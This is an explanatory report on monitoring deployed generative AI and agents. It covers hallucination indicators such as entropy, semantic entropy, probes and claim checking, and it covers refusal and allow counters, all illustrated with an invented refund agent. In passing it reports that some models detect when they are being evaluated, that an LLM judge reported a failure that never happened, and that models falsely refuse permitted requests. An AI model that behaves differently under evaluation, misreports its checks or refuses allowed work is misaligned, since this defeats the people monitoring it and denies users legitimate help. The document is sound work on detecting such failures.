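# Hallucination indicators and refusal and allow rates as signals for monitoring generative AI and agents in use

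## What can be measured while a generative or agent system is in use?

A generative AI system produces text, images or other content in response to a request. Most of those that companies offer customers use a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to continue a passage one fragment (a "token") at a time. A model that can also call tools, for instance to look up an order or move money, is called an agent. These systems can hallucinate, which means stating things that are false or unsupported by the information they were given. They can also break the operator's rules or refuse customer requests that the rules allow.

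Operators rarely learn of either at the time, because they have no correct answers to check the system against. Instead, they watch monitoring signals, which are quantities they compute from a running system's inputs, outputs, internal states or actions and use to judge its behaviour. A hallucination indicator is a signal that correlates with hallucination but does not prove that it occurred. A policy counter keeps a running count of the requests or actions refused, blocked, allowed or confirmed in each category.

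### One request from start to finish

In an invented example, a customer-service agent handles 100,000 requests a day, answers from company documents and can issue refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived with a cracked lid and asks for a refund. An input filter, separate from the model, checks the message for abuse and attempts to manipulate the agent. The model reads the message and the company's standing instructions, then searches the company's documents and retrieves the refund policy. It calls one tool to find the order and another to refund £40, then drafts a reply. An output filter checks the draft, and the customer reads that the money will arrive within five days.

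| Point | What the operator can log | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Category, score, decision | Blocked requests per category |
| Model | Model version, token counts, reason for stopping, sometimes the probability of each token | Measures of uncertainty; refusals, once a detector recognises them in the text |
| Retrieved documents | Search query, identity and relevance score of each document | Weak or empty searches; material for checking the answer |
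| Tool call | Tool, arguments, result, error code | Actions allowed, blocked or confirmed; mismatches with what the agent later claims |
| Output filter | Score against the documents, policy category, decision | Share of drafts without support; blocked answers |
| Reply | Final text, the customer's next message, complaints | Late evidence of error |

A trace is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a list of standard field names from an open-source project for collecting such records, has fields for nearly everything in the table, including evaluation scores and the evaluator's explanation of them. But a trace can follow the standard and still be useless for checking an answer. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires the record of an agent's run to include the names of the operation and the model's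 provider, plus an error type if the run failed. The text of the messages sent to the model is opt-in, with good reason, because customers' messages are full of personal data. An operator who leaves the text out can still count tokens and errors, but cannot check later whether the refund policy supported the reply.

### Why uptime and error rates miss a false answer

Suppose the model says a refund takes five days when it actually takes fifteen. The search still returned a document, the tools returned success codes, and the model took no longer to write the false sentence than it would have taken to write a true one. Ordinary software monitoring tracks error rates, response times and availability. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that these measures show whether a system responded, but not whether the response was any good. It counts 53% of verifiable public incidents as silent, but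 public incidents are a selected group, so the figure does not give a rate for failures in general.

Agents can also fail silently, which *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) defines as leaving a task incomplete with no exception, error code or spike in latency. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to run agents, describes a scheduling agent whose user asks it to keep an old appointment until a new one is certain. The agent cancels the old appointment first and then finds no free slot. Every call succeeds, but the calls are in the wrong order. In another example from the survey, an agent files a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and reimburses it, and the trace looks normal.

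The best figures from a large operator are a little old. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examines Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for other cloud services. In 14.5% of the severe incidents that the team read closely, the service returned a bad result without any error. Part of the gap in human reporting is probably due to the generative services being new, since 45.9% were still in development or preview and many of their monitors were adapted from ones for other kinds of service. But it isn't clear that more tests of the usual kind would close the gap. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a production agent system with 4,286 tests and 827 governance checks, all of which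 passed during most of its silent failures. The most productive way to detect failures was to have a person look at the product as a user would.

Testing before release catches some bad answers, but testers work with a fixed set of questions in a controlled setting. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can behave differently when given the same input twice, that real use brings variations no test set contains, and that some models have detected that they were being evaluated. Tests can also miss rare failures. If the customer-service agent fails badly once in 10,000 requests, a test of 1,000 typical requests has about a 90% chance of finding no such failure, while the live system produces ten a day. Answers that were correct during testing can also become wrong, for example if the company changes its refund policy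 a week later.

### Two senses of hallucination

The term "hallucination" began in machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source text. Summarisation researchers then used it for any passage that the source document did not support, even a true one. As chatbots spread, it came to mean fluent statements that are false about the world. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) divides hallucinations into two main types. Faithfulness hallucinations conflict with the instructions, the supplied material or the preceding text, and factuality hallucinations conflict with world knowledge.

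An answer's groundedness (whether the supplied sources support it) does not determine whether it is true. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. The answer is true but contradicts the source. If the customer-service agent's document store still holds last year's refund policy and the agent repeats it, the answer is fully grounded but false. If the agent adds that goods sold to consumers in the European Union carry a two-year legal guarantee, and no company document mentions this, the statement is true but ungrounded. A check against the documents would therefore pass the outdated refund policy and flag the correct statement about the guarantee.

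Liu and colleagues try to bring both senses under one definition. Someone must first specify a reference world $W$ (the company's documents, say, or the facts at large) and a conflict policy $P$ that settles which source wins when two disagree. Each claim $c$ in an answer $y$ to an input $x$ then comes out true, false or unknown, and

$$y \text{ hallucinates} \iff \exists\, c \in C(y):\ T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false},$$

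where $C(y)$ is the set of claims in the answer and $T_{W,P}$ is the function that assigns the verdict. Two things follow for anyone who wants to put a number on a dashboard. The claim about the legal guarantee is "unknown" relative to the company's documents, so it does not count here, although it would have counted under the older usage from summarisation; two operators with identical traffic can report different rates. And since one false claim is enough, long answers do worse than short ones. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being false, an answer with ten claims hallucinates almost 10% of the time.

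### What can happen to a request

Policy counters need their own distinctions, because a customer's request can go unfulfilled for several different reasons.

- Refusal: the model itself declines on grounds of policy. A customer asks for a neighbour's order history, and the agent declines to share it.
- Block: a separate filter stops a request, an answer or an action. The agent tries to refund £4,000, and a rule outside the model stops the call.
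- Abstention: the system declines because it lacks knowledge or evidence. No document covers whether the kettle works at 110 volts, and the agent admits that it does not know.
- Safe completion: the answer helps within the limits of policy. Asked how to disable the kettle's safety cut-out, the agent explains why it trips and where to get a repair.
- Allow: the request or action goes through. The customer with the cracked lid gets £40.

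Some actions also wait for a person to confirm them. A false refusal is a permitted request that the model refused or a filter blocked, such as a question about "killing" limescale that a violence filter blocks. A false allow is a prohibited request or action that the system allowed, such as a refund on somebody else's order. Malfunctioning content filters, which let harmful material out or stopped valid requests, accounted for 3.8% of the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues classified.

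Refusals, abstentions and a filter's stock messages can look the same in a log. "Sorry, I can't help with that" could be any of the three, so an operator who counts that phrase counts them all together.

### How good is a detector?

A detector is any rule, classifier or model that flags an item as a suspected hallucination or violation. An LLM judge is a detector that is itself a language model, and it can make the same kinds of errors as the model it monitors. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, the operators had a model criticise the previous day's outputs. It found a real fabrication but also reported a truncation that had never happened.

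Suppose reviewers read 1,000 of the agent's answers and find 50 that the documents do not support. The base rate (the share of all answers that are true cases) is 5%. A detector that flags 40 of those 50 has a sensitivity of 80%. If it leaves 855 of the 950 supported answers unflagged, its specificity is 90%. Of its 135 flags, 40 are correct, so its precision (the share of flagged answers that are true cases) is about 30%.

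Many detectors output a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which to flag a case. Researchers usually compare these detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random true case above a random harmless one. If the unsupported answer gets the higher score in 85 of 100 random pairs, the AUROC is 0.85; random scoring would give about 0.5. AUROC does not depend on the base rate, which makes it convenient for comparing methods, but precision does, so a detector with a high AUROC can still have low precision in real traffic.

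### Three uses of the same signal

Whether that detector is good enough depends on what the operator does with its flags. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation*, guidance for people who build agents on Amazon's cloud, recommends quite different uses for groundedness and confidence scores: rejecting outputs below a threshold, sending doubtful outputs for validation, and logging detections to measure how often they occur.

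Stopping individual answers is the most demanding use of a detector, because it must decide before the customer reads the reply and every false alarm withholds a correct answer. Run on all 100,000 daily requests, the detector above would catch 4,000 unsupported answers but also withhold 9,500 sound ones, which few companies would accept. Stopping early is much easier to justify when an action is hard to undo. Wang and colleagues ran an agent through 96 trials of small workflows, such as order processing, and deliberately corrupted a decision in 72 of them. When repair came only after the task had ended, the final state was correct in 99% of trials, but only 50% were free of unsafe operations, because an unsafe operation, such as changing the wrong order, still counts after it is repaired. Interrupting the agent as soon as a detector flagged an anomaly raised that share to 87.5%. The detector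 caught all 72 corrupted runs and raised no false alarms in the 24 clean ones, but this is far easier to achieve with planted faults than with live traffic.

A signal can be less accurate when it is used to choose cases for review than when it is used to block answers. If the company's staff can read 200 conversations a day, the signal only has to rank bad ones near the top. About three in ten flagged answers will be unsupported, compared with one in twenty answers picked at random. The same detector would stop too many sound answers if it were used to block them automatically, but in review those answers only take up the reviewers' time. Reviewers will still miss the unsupported answers it doesn't flag.

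An operator can estimate the rate of unsupported answers across all traffic even if the detector misjudges some of them, provided the operator knows how often it makes each kind of mistake. The detector flags 13.5% of answers when 5% are unsupported, and the operator needs its measured sensitivity and specificity to correct that figure. Because the estimate isn't urgent, the operator can run a slow and expensive check on a random sample. The sample must be random because the rate among answers selected for looking suspicious can't be applied to the rest.

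### What practitioners report missing

All of this presupposes that somebody can establish which answers were wrong, and operators often cannot. The report by Rao and colleagues, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, is the broadest collection of practitioners' complaints on the point. Its authors held three workshops in April and May 2025, with 33, 26 and 157 attendees, and reviewed 87 papers. They sorted the material into six categories of monitoring:

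- functionality (does the system still work as intended?)
- operational (is the service consistent across its infrastructure?)
- human factors (are its outputs good, and is it transparent to people?)
- security (can attackers exploit or misuse it?)
- compliance (does it follow laws, standards and directives?)
- large-scale impacts (does it promote human flourishing?)

The paper acknowledges that the categories overlap. Hallucination indicators fit under either functionality or human factors, policy counters belong mostly to compliance and security, and uptime is operational.

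On functionality, attendees worried more about how to monitor than about what to monitor. They lacked good reference answers to measure against, and one of the reviewed papers describes true labels after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". The refund agent's operator may learn about the fifteen days when an angry customer writes back, or may never learn about them. Attendees also asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, without which an operator can't tell whether a flag rate of 13.5% is good or bad. They wanted thresholds for deviation that would trigger a review.

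Attendees also lacked methods they trusted. They described a lack of standards for monitoring after deployment, and one asked whether anybody had assessed the commercial tools on sale. Another called the recording of uncertainty in monitoring results "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored". These are opinions from note-takers' records, and the literature review stopped in June 2025. The report is therefore evidence of what practitioners felt they were missing, not a test of any signal.

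## Can a model's own uncertainty show that it is hallucinating?

An operator without reference answers can still measure how uncertain the model was. A model that lacks good information about a question tends to spread its probability over several answers instead of concentrating it on one. Researchers measure this spread in several ways, some of which need only the text of the model's answers, while others need the probabilities it computes or access to its internals. All of these methods measure uncertainty rather than error, so their value to the operator depends on how well uncertainty predicts error.

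### Token entropy and perplexity

At every step a language model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the software picks one. Token entropy measures the spread of those probabilities:

$$h_t = -\sum_{v} p_t(v)\,\ln p_t(v)$$

Here $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at step $t$, and the natural logarithm gives the entropy in units called nats. Suppose the customer-service agent has written "Your refund will arrive within", and the next word could be "five" (0.90), "ten" (0.07) or "fifteen" (0.03). The entropy is about 0.39 nats. It would be about 1.08 nats if the probabilities were 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and 0 if "five" had a probability of 1.

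Perplexity uses only the probabilities of the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_m$ that ended up in the answer:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \ln p_t(x_t)\right)$$

Four tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a perplexity of 1.11. If one had a probability of 0.3 instead, the perplexity would be 1.46. The model already computes these probabilities as it writes, so both measures need almost no extra computation.

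But an average over a whole reply can hide uncertainty about the one word that matters. If 39 tokens have an entropy of 0.10 and the word "five" has 1.08, the mean is about 0.12, which looks like a confident reply. Token entropy also rises when the model could word the same answer in several ways. It divides probability among "five days", "5 days" and "a working week", although a customer would take them to mean much the same.

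### Comparing repeated answers

Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced SelfCheckGPT in 2023 for models whose token probabilities outsiders can't see. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the method rests on the intuition that a model will give consistent answers about facts it has learned. The operator has the model answer the same request several more times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and compares the original reply with the extra answers. If the original reply gives a period of five days and three of ten extra answers give a different period, a simple version of the score, the share of extra answers that disagree, would be 0.3.

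Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024, also uses repeated answers but measures how they divide by meaning. *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. Sample $K$ answers to the same request.
2. Test each pair for entailment, usually with a small language model trained for the purpose. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is.
3. Put two answers in the same group only if each entails the other.
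4. Take each group's share of the samples, $p_k$, and compute $H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$.

Two answers should count as agreeing only if each entails the other. A one-way test would count a vague answer as agreeing with a specific one. For example, "the refund arrives on Tuesday" entails "the refund arrives this week", but not the reverse.

Suppose the operator samples ten answers about the refund, and seven give the period as five days, two as ten days and one as fifteen. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy is $0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23$, or about 0.80 nats. If all ten answers give five days, there is a single group with a share of 1, and because the logarithm of 1 is 0, the entropy is 0 whether the true period is five days or fifteen.

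The version above counts samples, so it works on text alone. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) instead adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group, which requires token probabilities. It also replaces the entailment test with a comparison of embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and groups answers whose similarity exceeds 0.75. Comparing embeddings takes less computation, but it may well group "within five days" with "within fifteen days" because the wording is so similar.

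The number of samples matters too. If the model would give a different answer one time in ten, five samples will all agree on the usual answer 59% of the time, and ten samples 35% of the time. Pesaranghader and Li (2026) point out in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* that the entropy of a long reply describes the reply as a whole, so the operator has to split it into separate claims to find the doubtful one. High entropy also doesn't always mean that something is wrong, since a customer who asks for a gift idea could get ten different suggestions that are all good.

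### Does one answer hold enough information?

Sampling ten answers costs about ten times as much as writing one. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, propose a measure that needs only the original answer, the Calibrated Entropy Score (CES). They first collect answers that a person or an LLM judge considers sound and pool the entropies of all their tokens. For any value $z$, let $\hat F_0(z)$ be the share of those entropies that are no higher than $z$. A new answer with mean token entropy $\bar h$ and highest token entropy $h_{\max}$ then scores

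$$\text{CES} = \sqrt{\hat F_0(\bar h)\cdot \hat F_0(h_{\max})}.$$

If the mean is at least as high as 80% of the reference entropies and the maximum is at least as high as 99% of them, the score is about 0.89. Including the maximum ensures that the score reflects the doubtful "five", which an average alone would obscure. An operator with no labelled answers can build the reference from all answers if hallucinations are rare among them.

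The team tested ten models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's API, on eight sets of questions, with 500 answers for each combination. GPT-4.1-nano judged which answers were hallucinations. CES had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in about 72% of comparisons, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On GPT-4o-mini, AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.74 across the question sets for CES and from 0.53 to 0.65 for semantic entropy.

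Plain perplexity did almost as well as CES. For the two models with detailed results in the paper, the two measures never differ by more than about 0.02, and perplexity is sometimes ahead. The test is therefore stronger evidence that one answer can be as informative as several samples than it is for the CES formula. Token entropy differed detectably between hallucinated and sound answers in 72 of 80 combinations, but the typical gap between the means was small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation.

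Villani and colleagues computed the AUROCs on the same answers that supplied the reference distribution, which can inflate a method's scores. The bias is probably slight here, since the version without labels did just as well. Two other limitations matter more for the customer-service agent. The team tested only short answers, and they report that CES loses power on answers with fewer than ten tokens.

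### Mistakes that the model repeats

The central weakness of all these measures is that they cannot distinguish a consistent error, such as the ten identical wrong answers about the refund, from knowledge. An agent that answers from documents can easily make such errors. If it retrieves last year's refund policy, it writes "five" in every sample, with a probability close to 1.

Models also make consistent errors when no document has caused them. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested whether agreement among repeated samples could separate right answers from wrong ones when the model gave the answer a probability of at least 0.95. The AUROC was 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B, barely better than chance. In one class of errors by models trained to follow instructions, over 68% persisted through ten resamplings. The entropy of the next-token probabilities did somewhat better, at 0.686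 and 0.732, so the probabilities can still show a little uncertainty when the samples all agree.

This weakness may grow as models improve. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) argues that when models admit more often that they don't know, most of the remaining errors are confident ones, which uncertainty measures are least able to detect. It counts an answer as confident if the wording expresses no doubt. A model can phrase a guess firmly while its probabilities remain spread out, so uncertainty measures could still catch some of these errors. Still, the argument suggests that an operator who trains an agent to abstain should expect the entropy of its remaining answers to become less informative.

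Pesaranghader and Li recommend expected calibration error as a remedy. The operator sorts answers into bins by the model's confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were correct:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total number of answers. If a bin's average confidence is 0.92 and 75% of its answers are right, the gap is 0.17. This is useful for finding out how far to trust the confidence scores overall. It can't identify which of the confident answers are wrong, though, and it needs the labels whose absence sent the operator to uncertainty measures in the first place.

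### Errors that build on earlier errors

Long replies have a related problem. If the agent invents a "premium returns scheme" in its second sentence, it may go on to describe the scheme's deadlines and fees, and each new sentence follows naturally from the text before it.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, tested whether semantic entropy detects such follow-on errors. Four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters wrote long factual answers, and Claude used web search to label each claim as supported or unsupported. For every unsupported claim, the detector took 25 answers by the same model to the same prompt, sorted them by whether they supported, contradicted or were neutral towards the claim, and computed the entropy of the split. Mean entropy was 28% to 34% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first one in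 a run. In the largest model, it fell from 0.255 to 0.167 nats. Follow-on errors were also far more common than first errors (10,900 against 2,858).

Token entropy had a similar pattern. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.57 to 1.39 nats at the first unsupported claim, then soon fell to about 0.63. But the risk of another unsupported claim was still higher. In replies that mixed supported and unsupported claims, the next claim was unsupported 50% of the time after an unsupported claim and 29% of the time after a supported one.

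The experiment compares false claims with other false claims, so it shows that the signal is weaker for follow-on errors but not how many of them a given threshold would miss. The method may also cause part of the drop. If none of the 25 other answers mentions the invented scheme, they all count as neutral towards its fee, so the entropy is 0. Chakrabarti infers that SelfCheckGPT has the same weakness, since it too depends only on the model's own distribution of answers, but leaves the direct comparison to later work.

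The detector only has to catch the first false claim to hold back a whole reply. But an operator who estimates the number of false claims by counting high-entropy claims will undercount, especially in the most inaccurate replies.

### Probes on the model's internal states

A model may carry information about its own reliability that doesn't come out in its answers. As it processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A linear probe multiplies those numbers by a set of weights, adds them up and converts the total into a probability:

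$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}_i + b)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the hidden state of token $i$, $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training on labelled examples sets $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$. The probe learns from outside labels which internal patterns go with errors, so it isn't purely a measure of the model's doubt and may catch some confident mistakes.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates, citations and similar details while the model is still writing. To get labels, they had models write long answers full of specifics, then had Claude 4 Sonnet pick out the entities and search the web for each one. They gave every token its entity's label, and treated an entity as hallucinated if Claude found it unsupported or found too little information to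 decide.

Claude's labels are noisy. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with Claude on 84% of them. In a separate test, Claude found 729 of 904 planted errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. A probe trained on such labels will learn some of these mistakes, and the probe's score on long answers was measured against the same kind of labels.

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, and the team repeated the central result on Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B. Besides linear probes, they trained a version with LoRA adapters, small additions to the model's own weights that make the hidden states easier to read. The AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B were:

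| Test | Perplexity | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes' lead is largest on long answers, where the uncertainty measures do badly. The probes were not trained on the medical and mathematical questions, so what they learned evidently carries over. On short trivia with the smaller Llama model, though, token entropy slightly outperformed the linear probe, at 0.94 against 0.92.

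An AUROC of 0.90 still leaves many errors. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of real entities, the best probes catch about 70% of invented ones in long text. If flags were independent, a reply that names six real products, dates or places would have a 47% chance of at least one false flag at that threshold. Obeso and colleagues also tested making the model stop and abstain whenever a token's probe score was too high. Reducing hallucinations meaningfully this way also lost about half of the correct answers, and they conclude that the method isn't reliable enough for production.

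The probes are also a poor match for the customer-service agent because Obeso and colleagues designed them to detect details that are false about the world, not statements that contradict a supplied document. They may also miss a false relation between real things, such as a reply that gives the returns deadline for kettles as the one for toasters.

### How the methods compare across kinds of task

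Each of these teams chose its own models, questions and labels, so their figures are hard to compare. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 detectors on the same answers from four models (3 to 14 billion parameters) across 17 datasets. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers, and the team left out abstentions. Detectors that compare multiple answers to the same request got five extra answers per request. For five of the detectors, the table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the four models.

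| Task | Stated confidence | Perplexity | SelfCheckGPT | Semantic entropy | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.62–0.68 | 0.67–0.76 | 0.63–0.74 | 0.59–0.66 | 0.74–0.81 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.60–0.68 | 0.62–0.74 | 0.61–0.71 | 0.51–0.61 | 0.70–0.78 |
| Summaries | 0.51–0.56 | 0.54–0.64 | 0.59–0.70 | 0.52–0.56 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Mathematics | 0.54–0.66 | 0.63–0.78 | 0.61–0.81 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.75–0.83 |
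| Code | 0.54–0.61 | 0.54–0.68 | 0.55–0.63 | 0.57–0.67 | 0.60–0.73 |
| Tool calls | 0.50–0.69 | 0.66–0.83 | 0.60–0.68 | 0.60–0.63 | 0.86–0.93 |

The SelfCheckGPT column shows results for a version that looks for contradictions between answers. The probe is SAPLMA, a classifier trained on hidden states. The figures for semantic entropy on tool calls cover only two models.

Semantic entropy does surprisingly badly here. Perplexity beat it on all four models in question answering, retrieval and mathematics while using a fraction of the compute, although semantic entropy did better on code for three of the four. In experiments by Obeso and colleagues, semantic entropy scored 0.81 on trivia questions, so it can look useful or nearly useless depending on the model, task and implementation. Asking the model how confident it is usually worked less well than comparing its answers. On the smallest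 model, asking for confidence scored an average of 0.58 across all tasks, against 0.68 to 0.69 for the methods that compare samples.

The trained probe does best in most rows and does especially well on tool calls. But Li and colleagues split each dataset into training and test parts, so the trained detectors could learn from labelled answers to the same kind of task. An operator would need similar labels from its own traffic to expect similar results. Access to hidden states did not guarantee good results. On the smallest model, detectors with and without such access had almost identical averages, and two methods that used hidden states averaged 0.75 and 0.57.

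Most of the customer-service agent's work resembles the retrieval row, where perplexity scored between 0.62 and 0.74. That is good enough to help choose replies for review, but far too low to block them automatically. The models tested are also small by current standards, so the results may not carry over to the larger models behind many commercial agents.

### Remembering where the agent failed before

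Using a single threshold for all subjects makes uncertainty an even less reliable sign of hallucination. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mitigation of Hallucination for LLM-empowered Agents*, found that the semantic entropy of Llama-3.1-8B's answers varied a great deal between subjects such as law, health and fiction, but was fairly stable within each one. An entropy value that is unusually high for questions about delivery dates might be normal for questions about gifts.

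Their system, HalMit, therefore identifies in advance the kinds of questions on which each agent hallucinates. It sends the agent questions from a single field. GPT-4 judges the answers, and a person reviews uncertain cases. When an answer is a hallucination, HalMit stores the question and generates related ones, favouring the kinds of variation that raise semantic entropy. Once the agent is in use, HalMit compares each new question with the stored ones and flags it if it closely resembles a cluster of them. Otherwise, it samples several answers and checks whether their semantic entropy is higher than that of the stored questions.

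With Llama-3.1-8B, HalMit's AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.90 in four fields, while SelfCheckGPT's was between 0.74 and 0.86. The paper's text says SelfCheckGPT did better in the New York City field, but HalMit had the higher AUROC there too, 0.89 to 0.86, and SelfCheckGPT led on some of the other measures. The labels are crude, since the team counted an answer as a hallucination if it shared too few words with the reference answer, so a correct answer in different words could be counted as one. The paper calls these systems agents, but they answer medical and general questions from retrieved documents, so the results don't cover an agent that looks up orders and issues refunds.

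The stored failures are still useful because they can catch an error that the agent repeats every time. If the judge has found that the agent gets the refund period wrong, HalMit can flag the next question about refund periods even if all the samples agree. But it flags the question, not the answer, so it would keep raising the alarm even after the company corrected the document.

### What each method needs and what it costs

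| Method | Access needed | Extra cost per answer | All traffic? | Closed API? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text | One short extra request | Yes | Yes |
| Token entropy, perplexity, CES | Token probabilities | Almost none | Yes | Only if the provider returns probabilities |
| SelfCheckGPT | Text of several samples | Often five to ten more answers, plus comparisons | Usually too expensive | Yes |
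| Semantic entropy | Text of several samples; token probabilities in some versions | The same, plus tests of entailment | Usually too expensive | Yes, in the version that counts samples |
| Linear or LoRA probe | Model weights and hidden states | Almost none after training | Yes | Not on the provider's model |
| HalMit | Text | A search, and often several samples | Depends on how many questions resemble stored ones | Yes |

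With ten samples per request, the customer-service agent would have to write a million extra answers a day. Sampling only a random 1% of requests would reduce that to 10,000, which is manageable for estimating a trend. Grouping ten answers by meaning can also take up to 90 entailment tests, because each of the 45 pairs needs a test in both directions. A monitoring system could compute perplexity or CES for every reply to help choose which ones a person should read.

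An operator who uses a model through a closed API has fewer options. Some providers return the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, which is enough for CES, and others return none. Pesaranghader and Li suggest running the answer through a separate open model and measuring that model's entropy, but warn that this measures the second model's uncertainty, not the first's. Probes can also be run on a separate model. When Obeso and colleagues used probes trained on one model to read the output of another, the AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower, though this requires an extra pass over the text. Errors by larger models were harder to detect than errors by smaller ones, which is a drawback when using a small open model to check a frontier model.

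Resampling also needs care when the system can take actions. If the operator reran the whole request ten times, the customer with the cracked kettle might get ten refunds. It is safer to replay the recorded search and tool results and resample only the final text, but then every sample relies on the same retrieved policy, even if that policy is out of date.

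## Can answers be checked against sources, the web or users' complaints?

Comparing an answer with outside evidence can catch errors that uncertainty measures miss. For example, if the agent gives the same wrong refund period every time, its uncertainty stays low, but the refund policy contradicts its answer. The evidence can come from the documents the agent retrieved, the web, or the customer who read the answer.

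### Checking an answer claim by claim

Suppose the agent tells the customer with the cracked kettle: "You're entitled to a full refund because the kettle arrived damaged. We'll pay it to the card you used. You don't need to send the kettle back. The money will arrive within five days." A typical checker works in four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense on its own. "We'll pay it to the card you used" becomes "The company pays the refund to the card used for the purchase".
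2. A search finds the passages most relevant to each claim. To measure groundedness, it covers only the material the agent had.
3. A detector judges whether the passages support the claim. An entailment model estimates the probability that the claim follows from the passage. An LLM judge reads both and gives a verdict.
4. A rule combines the verdicts into a result for the whole answer.

| Claim | Passage in the refund policy | Verdict |
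|---|---|---|
| Damage on arrival entitles the customer to a full refund | "We refund goods damaged in transit in full" | Supported |
| The company pays the refund to the card used | "We return money to the original payment method" | Supported |
| The customer can keep the kettle | "Customers may keep damaged goods that cost under £50" | Supported, if the checker knows the price |
| The money arrives within five days | "Refunds take up to fifteen days" | Contradicted |

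One in four claims in this answer fails, so its claim-level error rate is 25%, but an answer-level measure counts the whole reply as a hallucination. If a tenth of the agent's replies had the same error rate and the rest were equally long and had no errors, the operator could truthfully report that 2.5% of claims or 10% of answers were wrong.

Each step can go wrong. If the first model leaves the refund period off its list, the later steps never check it. If the search misses the sentence about fifteen days, the verdict changes from "contradicted" to "not mentioned". A checker given the policy but not the order can't confirm that the customer may keep the kettle, so it raises a false alarm. Checking is also expensive, since four claims per reply would mean 400,000 verdicts a day. An operator could reduce the cost by checking a sample, or by sending an LLM judge only the claims that a cheaper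 entailment model rejects.

Separating claims that the sources contradict from claims they don't mention can change which model looks better. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) reports separate rates for the two in systems that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means answering from retrieved documents, as the customer-service agent does. On questions written by experts, GPT-4 often had slightly lower hallucination rates overall, but GPT-5 consistently made fewer claims that contradicted the evidence. A company that mainly fears telling customers the opposite of its policy should probably prefer the model with fewer contradictions.

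### Supported but false, true but unsupported

A groundedness checker would pass the five-day claim if it relied on last year's policy, and would flag a correct remark about the European Union's two-year guarantee. A web search would confirm the guarantee but might not reveal that the refund period is outdated, because the company's site could still show the old policy. Payment records would be better evidence because they show when earlier refunds arrived.

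Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write the two standards as separate formulas. For an answer $a$ and reference material $R$:

$$y_{\text{faith}} = 1 \iff \exists\, c \in \text{claims}(a):\ R \not\models c$$

$$y_{\text{fact}} = 1 \iff \exists\, c \in \text{claims}(a):\ R \models \neg c \ \text{ or } \ (c \text{ is specific and false})$$

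Here $R \models c$ means that the reference supports claim $c$, and $R \models \neg c$ means that it contradicts $c$. A value of 1 marks a hallucination. The remark about the guarantee gets $y_{\text{faith}} = 1$ and $y_{\text{fact}} = 0$. The five-day promise copied from last year's policy gets $y_{\text{faith}} = 0$ and $y_{\text{fact}} = 1$.

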